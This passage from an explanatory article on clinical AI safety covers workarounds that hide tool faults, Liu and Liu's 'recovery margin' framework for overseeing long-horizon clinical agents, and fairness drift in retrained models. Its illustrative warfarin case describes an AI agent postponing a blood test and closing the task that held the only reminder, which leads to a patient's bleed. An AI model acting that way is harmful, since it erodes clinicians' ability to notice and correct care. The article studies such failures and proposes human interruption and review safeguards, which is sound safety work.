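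Praising staff for working around a bad tool can also become a way to excuse the tool. *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* warns that successful workarounds can hide weaknesses in a system. After the unit change, for example, worried nurses at the imaginary hospital might make extra rounds and find an average of 1.2 of the two cases the alert misses each day. The ward would still catch 80% of cases. If flu then kept several nurses at home and the extra rounds stopped, the rate would drop to 50%.

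The hospital could expose the fault by recording who found each case first. Staff skill can also be a reason to reject a tool. UC Davis Health in California tried BioButton, a chest sensor that sent alerts about changes in vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. After about a year, UC Davis decided not to adopt it, because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

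### How much time is left to correct care?

Liu and Liu (2026) start from the patient's care in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*. They consider AI agents that pursue a clinical goal over days or months by ordering tests, sending messages and updating records. Such agents are beginning to reach patients. Scientific American reports that an AI agent renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot.

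An agent's earlier actions change the situation it acts in next, so a series of reasonable steps can lead to a dangerous result. Liu and Liu therefore ask how much "recovery margin" remains, meaning the opportunity to correct a course of care before it is too late. This margin has at least three parts.

| Reserve | What it covers | What to check for a patient on warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Whether treatment can still correct the problem in the patient's body | Latest blood test and trend, bleeding, new illness |
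| Operational | Whether staff can monitor, reach and treat the patient soon enough | Days until the next test is due, how to contact the patient, who can review the result |
| Epistemic | Whether staff have enough reliable information to recognise the problem and choose a response | Age of the last result, full list of medicines, source of the dose instructions |

Liu and Liu don't combine the reserves into a single score or let a good value in one make up for a critical shortage in another, because a patient in excellent health is still in danger if nobody can reach her.

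Before the margin runs out, the staff and their AI tools must be able to do four things:

- recognise that it is no longer safe, or no longer properly authorised, for the agent to continue
- interrupt the agent
- reconstruct what has happened to the patient and what the agent has done
- redirect care to a course that is clinically acceptable and, as far as anyone knows, consistent with the patient's wishes

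Liu and Liu illustrate the idea with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Doctors monitor it with a blood test called the INR, which rises as the blood takes longer to clot. A patient with stable results is travelling when a test is due. The following version of the case uses invented dates and figures.

On day 0, the agent postpones the test for ten days, as its protocol allows, and leaves the dose unchanged. It tells the patient that his last INR was in the right range and closes the task of contacting him, which deletes the only reminder. No clinician is responsible for the new test. On day 3, the patient catches a chest infection, and a local doctor prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. Day 10 passes without a test. His INR has risen from 2.5 at the last test to 6, but nobody knows. On day 14, he has a bleed in the brain.

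On day 0, when the patient was well, the agent used up most of the operational reserve by removing the reminder that would have brought staff back to him. The antibiotic then reduced the epistemic reserve, because his list of medicines was out of date. He still had biological reserve on day 10, since doctors can usually bring down a high INR before bleeding starts, but nobody knew they needed to act.

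Liu and Liu distinguish recoverability from reversibility, which is whether someone can undo a particular action. The postponement was reversible, because anyone could have booked an earlier test, yet it helped make the patient's care unrecoverable. Care can also remain recoverable after an irreversible action. A surgeon can't put back a thyroid gland, but the patient can stay well on hormone tablets.

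To stop the agent in time, the clinic has to work backwards from the deadline. If it takes a day to reach the patient, a day to get a test and a day for a doctor to review the result and act, someone must start by day 7. Liu and Liu propose a "reauthorization boundary", a point at which the agent loses some of its permissions until a person reviews the case. Separate software, which the agent can't alter, would keep the test on a list with a deadline and a named owner. If nobody had confirmed the test by day 7, the software would block the agent from postponing it again or changing the dose.

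The agent could still help contact the patient, who would continue taking warfarin unless a clinician told him otherwise. The software would alert the clinic, then a backup service if nobody there accepted the case. Clicking the alert wouldn't count as acceptance. A clinician would have to work out what the agent had done, take responsibility for the overdue test and decide what to do next.

### Can anyone measure the margin?

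Liu and Liu's proposal is untested. They describe their framework as conceptual and their warfarin sequence as an illustration, and they say that nobody has validated recovery margin as a clinical measure. But they make two predictions that studies could disprove. A low recovery margin should predict unsafe delays and difficult takeovers better than illness severity and the agent's task scores do. Their safeguards should reduce these failures more than existing safeguards do, without creating too many needless alarms or too much extra work.

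Existing tests of AI agents don't settle the matter. The best system in PhysicianBench, a set of 100 long tasks in electronic records, succeeded at 46% of them. In PatientAgentBench, agents completed between 93% and 100% of their tasks but scored between 32% and 88% on judging how urgently patients needed care. Task completion is a poor guide to safety, since the agent in the warfarin example also completed its task.

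Operational reserve is the easiest part to estimate because a clinic can count days and staff. Biological reserve is much harder to estimate, since two patients with the same INR can have very different risks of bleeding. An old INR doesn't help either. Liu and Liu stress that a missing INR means uncertainty and doesn't show that the patient is safe.

A clinic could allow for this uncertainty by intervening early, but that creates work. Suppose an agent manages 2,000 patients on warfarin and 5% of them reach the boundary each week. At ten minutes each, the reviews take nearly 17 hours a week. If almost all the patients turn out to be fine, clinicians may start approving cases without looking closely. Liu and Liu acknowledge this risk, and would rather give the agent fewer tasks than switch off its safety alarms.

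A cheaper safeguard might work just as well in simple cases. A nurse checking a list of overdue tests every morning would have caught the warfarin patient's missed test on day 11, three days before the bleed. The more elaborate system would have to outperform that list to justify its cost. Even so, recovery margin fits medicine better than a fixed recovery time, because it relates the deadline to the patient and can warn staff before any harm is visible.

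### When one group of patients stays worse off

The retrained alert that got worse for cancer patients fell below the imaginary hospital's 60% floor, but a smaller loss can go unnoticed. Suppose another retrained alert also catches 80% of cases overall, and one in ten sepsis patients is on dialysis.

| | Share caught before the fault | Share caught after retraining | Missed per year before | Missed per year after |
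|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis patients (146 cases a year) | 80% | 62% | 29 | 55 |
| Other patients (1,314 cases a year) | 80% | 82% | 263 | 237 |
| All patients | 80% | 80% | 292 | 292 |

Both groups are above the floor, yet the hospital misses 26 more dialysis patients a year. These patients may also have less biological reserve than others, since doctors can't safely give some of them the usual amount of fluid.

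*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes differently across groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) measured it in 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, both unchanged and with recalibration whenever predicted risks drifted too far from observed rates.

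The pneumonia model was at first 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Over the decade its accuracy fell for both groups, but more for Black patients. Davis and colleagues recalibrated the model four times, which improved its performance in both groups but didn't close the gap that had opened.

One likely reason is that recalibration applied the same correction to everyone with the same predicted risk. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk of pneumonia for 900 patients from one group, of whom 8% develop it, and for 100 patients from another, of whom 4% do. The best single estimate for all 1,000 patients is 7.6%, which is close to the true risk for the larger group but almost double the true risk for the smaller one.

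Only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how many of the patients who don't develop it are correctly cleared by the model. The gap therefore probably means that more Black patients would have received needless warnings, which could put someone off an operation they need, rather than that the model missed many more cases of pneumonia among them. The researchers call the study exploratory, and they had too few patients to examine other racial groups.

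Recalibration had mixed effects on the gap in accuracy between men and women. It returned the gap nearly to its original size for readmission, partly limited its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. Without updates, the pneumonia model's risk estimates stayed about as accurate for women and got worse for men, so the gap on this measure narrowed. Recalibration improved the estimates more for men, which left a wider gap. A hospital that tracked only the gap would have preferred the model without updates, even though its estimates had got worse for men, so it needs to track performance for each group too.

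Patients can also have unequal margins even when the AI treats them identically. In the warfarin example, the clinic needs three days to reach, test and treat the patient, so it must act by day 7. For a patient on an island where a nurse takes blood once a week, the clinic may need eight days and must then act by day 2. Liu and Liu would consider these differences when deciding how much an agent may do, but they warn that restricting the agent can also harm patients who have no clinician to take its place. They also want hospitals to improve access to testing and treatment where they can.

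The imaginary hospital has an easier choice because it already has a fallback. If the simple score catches 70% of dialysis patients, the hospital would miss about 12 fewer patients a year by using that score for them and the retrained alert for everyone else.
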